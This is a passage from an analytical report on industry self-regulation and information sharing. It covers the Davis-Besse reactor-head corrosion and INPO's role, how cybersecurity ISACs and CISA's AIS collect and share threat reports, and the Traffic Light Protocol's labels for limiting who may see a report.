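| Boric acid on the head in 1996, 1998 and 2000, increasingly red or brown | Blamed old leaks from the joints above, though they had found no such leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998 |
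| Boric acid clogging the coolers for the air around the reactor | Cleaned the coolers 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002 |
| Acid blocking the filters of radiation monitors that help to detect leaks | Changed the filters as often as daily instead of monthly, and moved the points where the monitors took in air |
| Rust in the same filters from May 1999 | Installed four portable air filters and planned a thorough search for the source, then apparently made only routine inspections |
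| Unexplained leakage of three to five times the earlier average, even after a repair in May 1999 | Did not pursue it vigorously, since it was well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute |

The rust should have been the most alarming sign. A laboratory that analysed it concluded from the fineness of the particles that they had probably come from a very small steam leak. The stainless steel and nickel alloy parts would not have produced that much rust, so carbon steel was dissolving somewhere near the reactor.

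The head was hard to inspect because staff had to push a camera through small drainage holes at the base of the structure above it. In 1996 an engineer estimated that they could see only 50 to 60 per cent of the surface. The reactor's manufacturer had proposed cutting larger openings. Davis-Besse took up the idea in 1990, dropped it in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times.

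By the outage in April 2000, the acid had flowed out through the drainage holes, and staff estimated that 15 gallons lay outside. On the inspection video, some of them sounded astonished by the "mountains" of deposits. They washed the head with hot water, but after the first day someone removed the equipment without consulting the engineer in charge. The head went back on the reactor on schedule, with acid still covering the area around the centre.

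The company newsletter announced that the cleaning had succeeded. The plant's quality auditors praised the engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in removing the acid. The auditors had read the paperwork but had not looked at the head, watched the cleaning or seen the videos.

Boric acid had also damaged other equipment at Davis-Besse. In 1998 acid leaking from a valve dissolved one of its steel nuts completely, 93 per cent of another and 30 per cent of a third. The company responded with better procedures and an hour of training, which some of the people who later dealt with the reactor head did not attend. In May 2001 one of the plant's engineers presented the case at an industry workshop, ending with a slide that read, "May your boric acid always be white!" One of the lessons presented was that staff had failed to recognise red-brown deposits as a sign of major corrosion, and by then such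 deposits had been lying on the reactor head for years.

The NRC task force attributed much of this to an emphasis on production. The plant had cut its engineering staff from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001 and its engineering budget by almost 60 per cent after inflation. The engineer who coordinated the work on boric acid was also responsible for several of the plant's pumping and cooling systems. Staff worked hard on any symptom that might force a shutdown, such as a blocked filter, but made much less effort to find the leak when the reactor was already shut down for refuelling.

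### The inspectors on site

The task force concluded that by the spring of 2000 the NRC's resident inspectors had most, if not all, of the information they needed to work out that a nozzle was leaking. The senior inspector knew that April that there was boric acid on the head, but he expected the company to deal with it and did not tell his supervisor. None of the inspectors whom the task force interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion or this type of cracking.

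The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it spent less time there. In 1999, when the filters and coolers were clogging most often, inspectors spent 1,422 hours on the plant, compared with an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the region. For about a year the plant had one resident inspector instead of two. The regional office was busy with three other plants that had been shut for long periods because of performance problems. In Schaefer's public radio report *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the NRC would have fewer surprises if it spent more time inspecting the plants that were running.

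In November 1999 the NRC relaxed the rule that could force Davis-Besse to shut down when its radiation monitors were out of service. The official who handled the change did not know that acid and rust were making the monitors unreliable. The NRC also had a procedure, dating from 1991, for inspecting how plants control boric acid. It never used the procedure at Davis-Besse, and cancelled it in 2001 because inspectors rarely used it anywhere.

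GAO especially criticized the NRC's decision to let the plant run until February 2002. The NRC had no guidance for such decisions, so it used guidance written for licence changes, and it took more than a year to give its reasons. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and even the NRC's own estimate was higher than it generally accepts. The NRC had also considered only the chance of a nozzle breaking and had ignored corrosion of the head.

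FirstEnergy made the decision harder by not showing the NRC the videos or describing how much red-brown acid remained. It instead presented still pictures of clean nozzles and said that acid hid some of the others. The task force thought the NRC might have discovered the leak a few months sooner if it had examined the plant's own records that autumn.

### The bill

The reactor stayed shut for two years, until the NRC approved its restart in March 2004. Repairs and replacement electricity cost FirstEnergy about $600 million. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history and more than four times what it had proposed for Peach Bottom. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries later convicted two former employees over the false statements and acquitted a consultant.

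The two payments together were less than 6 per cent of what the shutdown cost, so even without them the owner had a strong financial reason to find the leak in 1999. But a longer outage would have been a certain and immediate expense, and the company's own engineers had dismissed the possibility of a hole in the reactor head.

### What INPO had said and seen

INPO had warned its members about boric acid. The NRC task force counted 18 INPO documents between 1981 and 2002, most of them about how corrosive the acid is, with examples of plants that had to stay shut longer to repair the damage. Alongside these documents, the task force describes a detailed account of the crack at Bugey that operators of pressurized-water reactors received in 1993. The account covered the French inspections of the whole head, the electrical tests, and insulation that allowed for a leak detector. It ended with a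 request that operators look for better ways to find and monitor cracks.

Davis-Besse made little use of this information. Many of its managers and engineers did not know about corrosion at other plants, and the plant processed outside reports slowly. It dealt with a report of the Oconee cracks only after finding the hole in its own reactor head.

An INPO evaluation should uncover this sort of neglect, since the visiting team checks whether a plant has acted on warnings. If INPO kept to its usual schedule, its teams went to Davis-Besse three or four times between the 1996 outage and the discovery. They could not have seen the head while the reactor was running, but they could have asked why crews kept going in to wash acid off the coolers and whether anyone knew where it came from.

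It is unclear whether they asked. INPO does not publish its evaluations or ratings, and the task force's chapter on how managers and outside reviewers oversaw the plant includes neither for Davis-Besse. The chapter does mention "third-party reviews" without naming the reviewers, and INPO may have carried out one or more of them. Some of these reviews noted the plant's long history of leaks and the dissolved nuts, but none connected these problems with the other symptoms. The plant's reputation as a good performer does not indicate its INPO rating, because the NRC formed that opinion through its own assessments.

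INPO could have failed in two ways. Its teams may have missed the pattern, in which case they needed to look harder at equipment. Or they may have told FirstEnergy's chief executive about it without result, as happened with Philadelphia Electric in the 1980s, in which case INPO needed more power over its members. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the evaluations.

### The leaked analysis

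In November 2002 INPO sent the industry a confidential report on Davis-Besse, and somebody leaked it to the New York Times. According to Schaefer, INPO told utilities that the root cause of the damage was that the plant had put production ahead of safety, and that this could be a broader problem in the industry. INPO's spokesman, Terry Young, would not discuss the details but said that human failings had accounted for a growing share of plant problems in recent years.

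INPO's diagnosis was close to that of the NRC task force, whose public report of 30 September found a "schedule driven work environment" and managers who didn't ask enough questions. INPO evidently didn't soften its criticism of FirstEnergy in front of the other members. It also told those companies, which pay for INPO, that they might have the same fault.

The leak therefore gives some support to INPO's claim that privacy encourages frank criticism, but not much, because the hole was public knowledge by November and criticising FirstEnergy took little courage. A frank report to the company's chief executive in 1999 would be much better evidence. The leak also revealed a drawback of privacy. INPO suspected a wider problem but had not intended to tell people who lived near other reactors, who had an interest in knowing.

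### How much did secrecy matter?

A critic of INPO could argue that the plant decayed because its toughest reviewers reported in private. If INPO had published what it saw, a newspaper or a group like the Union of Concerned Scientists could have asked why the plant was washing acid off its coolers every few weeks. The NRC might also have found it harder to keep calling the plant a good performer. NRC staff could read INPO's evaluations at the plant, but the agency was paying less attention to INPO's other material. A 1998 review of how the agency handled safety data, done mainly to save effort, recommended that a central office stop screening INPO documents. The NRC closed that office the following year and moved its work elsewhere.

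But this argument assumes that INPO's evaluations were critical. If they were favourable, publishing them would have made everyone more confident in the plant. The argument also assumes that outsiders would have understood the evaluations, which is doubtful. In 1999 five successive NRC inspection reports discussed the leakage and related problems, including the clogged filters, and the last said that nobody knew where the corrosion products were coming from. The reports were public, but apparently no outsider connected the corrosion products with the reactor head. Even the NRC, an outsider with inspectors on site and the power to close the plant, accepted the company's explanations.

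FirstEnergy's own secrecy demonstrably did harm. When the company asked the NRC for more time, it did not show the agency its videos of the acid on the reactor head. INPO's promise of confidentiality had little to do with this, and the law already required FirstEnergy to give the regulator accurate information.

There is more evidence that the operator and the regulator failed at their jobs. Between 1980 and early 2002 the NRC issued 17 notices about boric acid leaks and corrosion, almost as many as INPO's 18 documents. Two of the notices described acid damage to reactor heads at Turkey Point in Florida and Salem in New Jersey, both in 1987. Anyone could read them, but people at Davis-Besse generally knew no more about those events than about the others. The plant had ignored both public and confidential warnings, and the NRC had not followed up on its own. The NRC task force concluded that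 the damage was preventable.

This explanation is convincing about the plant but understates INPO's responsibility. INPO exists partly because regulators miss things and utilities don't always heed the warnings they receive. If a plant could neglect warnings for that long while INPO was visiting it, either INPO's checks or its influence fell short.

Nobody at the time may also have been in a position to see the danger. The industry and the NRC believed that acid on a hot head would stay dry and that plants would notice a leak in time. In late 2001, even the NRC staff who opposed the delay were worried about cracks, and the possibility that acid was dissolving the head played no part in the decision. Sam Collins, who ran reactor regulation at the NRC, told Schaefer's listeners that the agency had learned something it had not suspected.

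However, people had enough information to suspect it. The French regulator had taken corrosion of the head seriously for a decade. Laboratory tests had shown that acid could remove 4 inches of steel a year, and some people at the NRC knew the results. An industry guidebook also described tests that found high rates of corrosion below the surface of the head, but NRC staff had not reviewed it because the industry never submitted it. The guidebook also listed clogged air coolers as a sign of small leaks. The assumption persisted because this evidence did not reach, or did not persuade, the people deciding whether to clean the head or close the plant.

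The failures of FirstEnergy and the NRC explain most of what happened, and the shared assumption explains why so many competent people were calm about it. Neither the failures nor the assumption depended on INPO's confidentiality, which did, however, keep the public from finding out how INPO had performed in the most serious test of its system since it was founded.

### What INPO changed

INPO issued its analysis as SOER 02-4, and plants had to act on reports of this type. INPO asked plants to review the Davis-Besse case with their managers, examine whether production was affecting their own safety decisions, and list any abnormal conditions they could not readily explain.

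The list was probably the most useful of these requests, because an evaluator can check it. Davis-Besse would have had to write down that rust from an unknown source was blocking its filters, and an evaluator could have asked about the source at the next visit. But the list depends on a plant admitting that it lacks an explanation. Davis-Besse always had one. It first blamed the joints above the head and later the safety valves, and it kept both explanations after its own inspections had ruled them out.

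In 2003, INPO began specialist visits on boric acid corrosion, the kind of damage that ordinary evaluation teams had been least equipped to find.

In November 2004 INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which it had prepared with people from the industry. Under its eight principles, everyone at a plant is personally responsible for nuclear safety, and leaders have to show that they are committed to it. The principles also call for decisions that put safety first, a questioning attitude and constant scrutiny of the plant's own performance.

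The principles describe quite accurately what was missing at Davis-Besse, but it is hard to tell from a plant's paperwork whether its staff follow them. In 2000 the plant had a procedure for controlling boric acid, a training course on corrosion and an audit that praised the cleaning of the head. An evaluator who read all three would have thought the plant took the problem seriously, and would have had to ask for the video to learn otherwise.

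## How ISACs collect and pass on reports, and with what results

An INPO evaluator could have asked Davis-Besse for its video of the reactor head. An ISAC has no inspectors to ask for such evidence, but it can pass on a warning within hours because much of what members send describes attackers in a form computers can read.

### A centre the government could only encourage

The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), which led to the ISACs, gave federal officials 180 days to find ways to help start a centre and left its design to the companies. It preferred voluntary participation and market incentives, and reserved regulation for cases where the market materially failed to protect the public. This possibility of regulation was a mild form of the government threat that David Victor saw behind successful self-regulation.

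The directive suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a model. A similar centre for computer attacks would have technical experts but no power to regulate or prosecute, so companies could report break-ins to it without fear that it would punish them. It would collect statistics on what was normal in each industry, pass reports between companies and keep a library of past incidents. The FBI would run a separate centre to investigate attacks and issue its own warnings. The directive also ordered studies of liability and other legal obstacles to sharing, so officials evidently expected companies to raise legal objections.

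After the banks, the telecommunications companies' existing coordination centre took on the role of an ISAC in early 2000, according to NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications. Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001) reported that 19 information technology companies announced the fourth centre in January 2001. A drawback of dividing the work by sector is that attackers target more than one, so a hospital may need a warning that starts in the banks' centre.

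People doubted from the start that companies would take part. In June 2001 the Congressional Research Service (2001) listed whether the private sector could and would share information with the government as one of the plan's unresolved issues.

### One report's route through FS-ISAC

Suppose the bank whose engineers wrote two pages about a break-in belongs to the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC). The centre's *Operating Rules* let the engineers enter their report in SHARE, its platform for threat reports, send it straight to its analysts, email it to a members' list or post it in CONNECT, a chat service.

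The alert that other members see in SHARE omits the name of the bank that sent the report, unless the bank explicitly agrees to include it. FS-ISAC's staff can know the sender, because software checks that the report came from a genuine member. Without this check, a criminal could send a false report and persuade banks to block one another's computers.

The software then extracts the indicators, in this case the internet addresses the intruders connected from. It compares them with earlier reports and with commercial databases that FS-ISAC subscribes to. If another bank had reported one of the same addresses three weeks earlier, after a wave of fraudulent emails, the emails and the break-in would now look like the work of one group, a connection neither bank could have made from its own records. An analyst also assesses the report and prepares the alert.

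FS-ISAC sends alerts to groups of members defined by criteria such as region, line of business and membership tier. If a bank sends a report without a Traffic Light label, recipients must treat it as amber, which under FS-ISAC's rules means they can share it only with staff who need it and the contractors who protect them.

Computers get the addresses separately. STIX, a standard format for describing threats, puts each address in a record that any compatible program can read. TAXII is a standard way for one computer to fetch these records from another. With both, a large bank can load a new address into its defences without anyone typing it in. Some members pay extra for this feed. FS-ISAC closes feed accounts that nobody has used for 90 days, which suggests that some members sign up but don't keep using the feed.

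A recipient can use the address to block future connections and to search its old records for past ones. The search may matter more, because a match could mean that the intruders are already inside. A bank that finds a match can tell the others what else it found, such as a second address or a file the intruders left behind, but the rules don't require it to. Someone also has to read the other half of the original report, which explains the trick, and switch off the setting it names.

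Members can talk to each other when a written alert would take too long. FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes new Rapid Response Calls, held within hours of an incident's announcement, in which people with first-hand information brief members. Older calls cover each region's threats twice a month.

FS-ISAC offers small rewards to members who contribute. It considers how much an applicant has shared before giving them a seat on the regional committees that decide how serious the threat to the sector is, and it gives annual awards for sharing. A bank that only reads other members' reports can miss out on both, but the rules don't take away its access to the alerts. The firms in the repeated game punished silence by cutting a member off, but FS-ISAC has no inspectors and could hardly do so fairly.

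### Who runs the centres and who pays

The electricity sector's centre, E-ISAC, belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. But E-ISAC's staff work separately from the enforcement staff. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments and belongs to a non-profit, the Center for Internet Security.

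| | FS-ISAC | E-ISAC | MS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Its own board and staff | NERC | Center for Internet Security |
| Who pays | Members, through dues that depend on their tier | Electricity suppliers, through charges that NERC collects | The federal government in large part until September 2025; since then members, with help from the Center |
| Who may join | Regulated financial firms and their trade associations | Owners and operators of the North American grid, among others | State, local, tribal and territorial governments, including public schools, hospitals and utilities |
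| Do members compete? | Yes | Some do | Hardly |

Dues make a centre answerable to its members but can keep out organisations that are poor and badly protected. FS-ISAC gives American banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets the option of receiving only the alerts it considers critical. These institutions don't use the members' platforms, so they contribute little and have little information to leak. This is a sensible exception to the idea that everyone should contribute, because a small credit union with one computer technician has few discoveries to report.

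E-ISAC's charges avoid the problem because suppliers pay NERC whether or not they use the centre, so they save nothing by staying out. However, the arrangement depends on NERC's authority to collect the money, which a voluntary association doesn't have.

FS-ISAC charges dues but has still grown well beyond the United States. It says it has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, which together hold $100 trillion in assets. A member bank therefore exchanges reports with thousands of organisations, and its engineers will never meet most of the people who work at them.

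### MS-ISAC without federal money

For more than 20 years, federal subsidies let state and local governments use MS-ISAC for free, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). In March 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, cut $10 million, about half of the centre's budget. The rest of the federal money ended that September, according to *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) from the National Association of Counties (NACo), whose members are among the centre's users.

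The March cut applied to the analysis and distribution of threat reports, help for governments under attack, training and meetings, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. The Center spent about $1 million a month to keep the service going and started charging members fees based on their budgets.

MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day its federal funding ended, including all 56 states and territories. By February 2026, two dozen states had some form of paid membership and more than 3,000 individual organisations had signed up, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). In mid-June, Cybersecurity Dive put total membership at 5,618, about 70 per cent lower than when the funding ended. The remaining members included 21 states, two territories, about 2,700 local bodies that had joined individually and 2,895 covered by statewide memberships. Fifteen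 states were paying for statewide memberships in June, and 16 by November.

Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left after reviewing its own security programmes and deciding that membership was not worth the money. John Gilligan, who runs the Center for Internet Security, called keeping almost half the states a "huge success", given how little time they had to find the fees.

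Each government that left had compared the fee with what it would get out of the centre. Rivalry can't explain these departures, since Kentucky doesn't compete with Washington for customers. A member's contribution also protects others, because the centre can warn other counties about an attack detected in one. A county has little reason to pay for that shared benefit, and a federal subsidy is one way to fund it. Gordon and colleagues found the same gap between private and shared benefits in their model of two firms.

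Local governments face obstacles besides the fee. Statewide memberships had made more than 25,000 local governments and agencies eligible to take part at their states' expense, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Standing Strong Together*. If that figure and the June count date from about the same time, only around one in nine had enrolled. Small towns may not know that they qualify, or may have nobody to read the alerts.

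TheRewritten supply of data fell much less than the membership, which dropped by 70 per cent. In June the centre was receiving data from about 400,000 devices with its security software, nearly 1,100 sensors that watch for intrusions, and thousands of users of a service that blocks malicious websites. All three numbers had fallen only slightly. Most of the members that left had probably sent little data. The centre had also only just begun removing thousands of governments that had neither paid nor cancelled, starting with those that used few of its services, so it may lose more data later.

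MS-ISAC's sensors also collect information from members who might not report attacks themselves. A county that installs one contributes information about attacks every day without anyone writing a report or asking a lawyer. But a sensor records only what attackers do on the network, so it misses human causes, such as a technician ignoring three warnings because she was also repairing the school's printers.

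In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the Center for Internet Security concluded that charging fees had done minimal harm to the quality of its threat information and had improved it in some respects. The Center is trying to sell memberships, so an outside check would be more convincing. The Center has cut staff, and new members now take a guided tour of a website by themselves instead of being welcomed by an employee. That saves money, but it removes a chance for members and staff to get to know one another.

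Federal money for MS-ISAC might return. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has drafted a bill that would give it $50 million a year, but he had not said when he would formally introduce it, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. Governments may also use a federal cybersecurity grant programme to pay for membership, but Congress had not funded it as of May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *State Tech Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity Grants*.

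Insurers consider ISAC membership when they insure local governments against cyberattacks, Cybersecurity Dive reported, so leaving an ISAC can make insurance harder to afford. Nuclear operators' insurer puts similar pressure on them to belong to INPO, although an ISAC can't tell an insurer how well a member protects itself.

### Ten million indicators from one company

The best public figures on sharing indicators come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a government service that CISA created in 2016. Congress had passed a law the year before to encourage companies and agencies to exchange threat information. The service is free, and its participants include companies, federal agencies, local governments, foreign partners and ISACs. Their computers send and receive indicators in real time through STIX and TAXII, and CISA removes the sender's identity.

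*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives the numbers for each year. The indicators include a smaller category called "defensive measures", such as a rule for detecting an attack.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
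| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2021 AIS lost half its participants, but the number of indicators fell by only 18 per cent. The following year it lost just 15 more participants, but the number of indicators fell by 92 per cent because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million, stopped sending them. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agency had security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS.

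The recovery in 2024 also came from a single participant, a cybersecurity company that joined in March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of those in the collection for federal agencies. Without it, the open collection would have held about 545,000 indicators, barely more than the 514,000 of the year before.

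Even the total of 10.3 million is misleading, because it adds the two collections together. The company supplied 89 per cent of one and 83 per cent of the other, about 4.4 million indicators in each case, so it very likely put the same ones in both. If so, there were fewer than 6 million different indicators.

Almost all the other participants therefore received much more than they sent. The model by Gordon and colleagues would predict this, but free-riding isn't the only explanation. Some federal agencies told CISA that they lacked the skills to produce useful indicators, and others didn't want to spend staff time preparing their data for outsiders. Participants with no indicators to offer do no harm by receiving them, and protecting those participants is part of the purpose of sharing.

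DHS OIG (2020) recommended that CISA get participants to share more and that it hire staff to train and recruit them. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, although participation grew. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reported that the information was not always good enough to identify and stop a threat. The Record reported that in 2024 the inspector general partly blamed the fall in participation on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

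For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 AIS participants for their views. Ten answered, all private companies, and they said that AIS was useful and effective. People who value a service are more likely to answer questions about it, and people who left because it was useless are hard to find. The inspector general also examined 34 unclassified indicators, out of more than 11 million over two years, and found that CISA had shared them promptly and adequately. The report doesn't say how many minutes or days counted as "promptly".

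Sending more indicators can make a service harder to use. Suppose a service sends 10 million addresses and one in a thousand is harmless, perhaps because an innocent company now rents the server. A bank that blocked them all would block 10,000 harmless addresses, some of which might belong to its customers. Participants told CISA that the quantity bothered them less than the difficulty of picking out the indicators relevant to their sector. Some security devices can also hold only a limited number of indicators. In response, CISA now scores each indicator so that participants can filter out those it trusts less.

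Secrecy also makes indicators less useful. If a bank may load a classified address only into specially protected equipment, the address does little to protect the rest of its network. In 2023 CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a few infrastructure companies. In 2024 it shared none, because it had decided that handling classified material took more technology and labour than the results justified.

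AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, which came to roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. In September 2025 CISA had no immediate plans to close it and promised to finish weighing its costs and benefits by the end of June 2026. The comparison will be difficult because prevented attacks are hard to count.

Still, inspectors could count what passed through AIS, while the ISACs publish less. FS-ISAC's review of 2025 lists about 5,000 people at its events and 68,000 at its online ones, but not how many reports members sent or what share of members sent any. An ISAC could publish that share without revealing anything confidential, and it would help prospective members see whether members exchange reports or mostly just receive them.

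MS-ISAC's publication practices give some indication of how quickly shared information loses value. It publishes finished reports about two weeks after members receive them, with the restricted material removed. Its free public feed contains indicators that came from public sources or that the centre no longer sees in active attacks on its members. Members are therefore paying mainly for speed. If attackers change their addresses within days, a list that arrives two weeks late is useful mostly for checking whether they have already broken in.

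### A warning that arrived and one that didn't

The number of indicators shared doesn't show whether anyone stopped an attack, but FS-ISAC's 2025 review gives one specific example of a member using its reports. North Koreans have been applying for remote computing jobs at foreign companies under false identities. FS-ISAC sent its members two reports about such workers, and one member used them to identify a person who had applied for 12 developer and engineering jobs at the firm.

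This is good evidence that sharing can help, because each application could have looked ordinary by itself and the firm needed outside information to recognise the applicant. But FS-ISAC chose the example and named neither the firm nor the applicant, so outsiders can't check it. It is also unclear whether the firm would otherwise have hired the person.

In another case, a report came too late to serve as a warning, and the damage was much greater. In February 2016 thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending false payment instructions in its name through SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another such messages. A year earlier, thieves had taken about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador in a very similar way, but SWIFT said it learned of that theft only after the one in Bangladesh.

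An earlier warning might not have saved the money in Bangladesh. The central bank would have had to read it, believe that it applied and change its security, and even nuclear plants, which are supervised far more closely, have failed to do this. But without a report from Ecuador, SWIFT could not have used that case to warn anyone. A list of the thieves' internet addresses might not have been enough, since they could have used new ones a year later. The useful lesson was that thieves could take control of a bank's payment system and send instructions that looked genuine, and Banco del Austro could not have passed that on without admitting that it had happened to them.

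### Attackers' addresses and members' mistakes

An indicator, such as an address, describes the attacker, while an account of a mistake describes the bank itself. A bank that shares an address tells its rivals that somebody tried to break in, which happens to every large bank. To share a mistake, it might have to disclose that an alarm went off on Friday, that the engineer on duty dismissed it as a fault, and that the intruders were left undisturbed all weekend. Customers, regulators, lawyers and the engineer's next employer would all find that more interesting than an address.

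In the earlier worked example, a report cost the sender 3, mostly because of a 2 per cent chance of a leak that would cost 100. Suppose software can send a list of addresses for 0.5, and a leak of the list would cost only 10. The list then costs the sender 0.5 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.7.

The sender would lose 20 if the rival had an accident. If it loses 0.7 by sending the list, it gains overall when the list cuts the rival's risk by more than 3.5 percentage points, since 0.035 × 20 = 0.7. If it loses 3 by sending the account of the mistake, the account has to cut the risk by more than 15 points. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company might sensibly send thousands of indicators and never describe an error, even if one honest page about the error would help its rivals more.

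Automation widens the gap between how easily firms share addresses and how easily they share lessons. FS-ISAC's software can extract an address from a report, compare it with others and send it to thousands of firms, but it can't do the same for a lesson about tired engineers on Friday evenings. Someone has to write the lesson down, and someone at each of the other banks has to read it and persuade a manager to change the rota.

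Indicators carry some risk for the sender because they may reveal when an attack took place or which systems the attackers were interested in. CISA officials told the inspector general that federal agencies tend to be reluctant to send data on their own security incidents through automatic connections, and that some prefer to share only with other agencies. These agencies have no competitors, so fear of embarrassment or of helping the attacker must also explain some of the reluctance to share in other sectors.

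ISACs ask members to describe their mistakes. FS-ISAC includes lessons learned from incidents in its list of things to submit, and has several ways of making them easier to submit.

One approach is to keep the group small. During an incident, FS-ISAC may open a private channel where only the affected firms exchange information about the attack, security advice and lessons learned, according to FS-ISAC's *Incident Response*. Everyone in the channel has suffered the same attack, so no firm has to admit a failure to firms that avoided it. Security chiefs of firms in the higher membership tiers also meet monthly in confidence, according to FS-ISAC. Because they expect to meet again, they have a reason to return favours and keep secrets, which is hard to expect of 5,000 firms. But the firms outside the channel, which have yet to be attacked, need the lesson most, so somebody has to rewrite it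 for them and get the victims' consent.

Anonymity lets a lesson reach more people. FS-ISAC also runs a separate forum for central banks and regulators, and says the forum's rules put anonymity first among the "cornerstones of sharing". Members need to believe that a submission won't help their competitors. Removing the name works well for a list of addresses, which looks much the same whichever bank sent it, but less well for an account of an incident. If a bank's cash machines fail across the country on Tuesday and an anonymous account of failing cash machines appears on Thursday, its rivals will guess who wrote it. When the name does stay hidden, the other members can't thank the sender.

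Combining several members' experience hides the source better. FS-ISAC's working groups produced more than 20 public guides in 2025. According to FS-ISAC, one member's clients were losing six- or seven-figure sums each time criminals took over an account through malicious advertisements, and the firm used one of the centre's guides to trace the fraud to its source and stop it. Such a guide can include lessons from many firms' errors without naming the firms, but it takes time to write and leaves out the awkward details that make a single case memorable.

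The analysts at the centre can help most with those details, provided that members trust them. A security chief may tell an analyst she has known for years that the alarm went off and nobody looked. The analyst can ask what the screen showed, remember that two other banks had trouble with the same alarm, and write a warning about it that names none of the three banks. Similarly, an MS-ISAC official told NACo that the centre was helping one member with an apparently new kind of attack and wanted to alert all the others at once, and they did receive the warning.

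Such help gives a member a reason to call while it is still in trouble, when it knows most about what went wrong and has had the least time to make its account more flattering. The help is also expensive because it requires experienced people who are free to answer the phone.

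## How the Traffic Light Protocol controls who sees a report

The Traffic Light Protocol lets a security chief mark a written report with a request to limit who sees it, in a form that recipients in many countries recognise. If she phoned an analyst about a missed alarm, she could ask him to keep it to himself, but anyone who receives a written report can forward it in seconds.

### From a British agency to an international standard

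TLP came from the UK's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre (NISCC), which the government set up to protect essential services from electronic attack, according to SCL's *NISCC and the Internet Security Threat*. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) says incident responders had used the protocol for "nearly two decades", which suggests they began using it in the early 2000s.

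European response teams, which deal with attacks on an organisation's or a country's computers, had their own version of the protocol by 2009. *ISTLP* (Stikvoort, 2009) adapted NISCC's rules for them. Visiting speakers who were not full members had to leave before anyone discussed RED information.

In September 2011, US-CERT, the US government's response team, began putting TLP labels on everything. Three years later it changed its definition of AMBER to include "parties who need to know", then reversed the change after 33 days, according to a timeline from US-CERT (2017). During those 33 days, a report marked AMBER could apparently reach more people than its author had intended.

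Other teams also disagreed about what the colours meant. TF-CSIRT, a European forum of response teams, gave this as a reason for a common standard. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association of such teams, published version 1.0 of the standard in August 2016. Version 2.0 followed in August 2022 and replaced version 1.0 at the start of 2023.

### What each label permits

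The definitions in the table follow version 2.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. FIRST counts four labels and treats AMBER+STRICT as a variant of AMBER.

| Label | Whom a recipient may tell | When the source may use it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Nobody else; at a meeting, the information stays with those present | Nobody can act on the information effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved |
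| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, when the source wants to keep clients out |
| AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients, to protect themselves and prevent further harm | Recipients need support to act on the information, but it is risky outside the organisations involved |
| GREEN | Peers and partner organisations in the recipient's community, but not through public channels | The wider community would benefit from knowing |
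| CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

FIRST defines an organisation as a group with formal membership and common policies. An organisation's clients are those who receive cybersecurity services from it, so most account holders are not clients of their bank in this sense. A community is a group with common goals, practices and informal trust, and can be as large as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country.

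The source chooses the label and must make sure recipients understand it. It can also add restrictions, which recipients must follow. Recipients need the source's explicit permission to share a report more widely than the label allows. CISA suggests asking each time, signing a standing agreement, or getting the source to add a sentence to the report naming the extra readers. People who received the same report can discuss it with one another whatever its label.

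Recipients sometimes have to make a label stricter. CISA tells government agencies and large companies to relabel an AMBER report AMBER+STRICT when they pass it to clients or subsidiaries. Otherwise a client could give the report to its own security supplier, the supplier could give it to its other clients, and AMBER would in practice mean the same as GREEN.

### One flaw under five labels

Suppose the bank that found the flaw in its remote-access product sends its two pages to a rival bank's head of security. The table shows who else she may give them to without asking permission, according to FIRST's definitions and CISA's guide.

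| Reader | RED | AMBER+STRICT | AMBER | GREEN | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer on her team | No | If he needs it | If he needs it | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer at a third bank | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A credit union whose network her bank protects | No | No | If it needs it | Yes | Yes |
| A florist with an account at her bank | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The contractor who runs her bank's firewall | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
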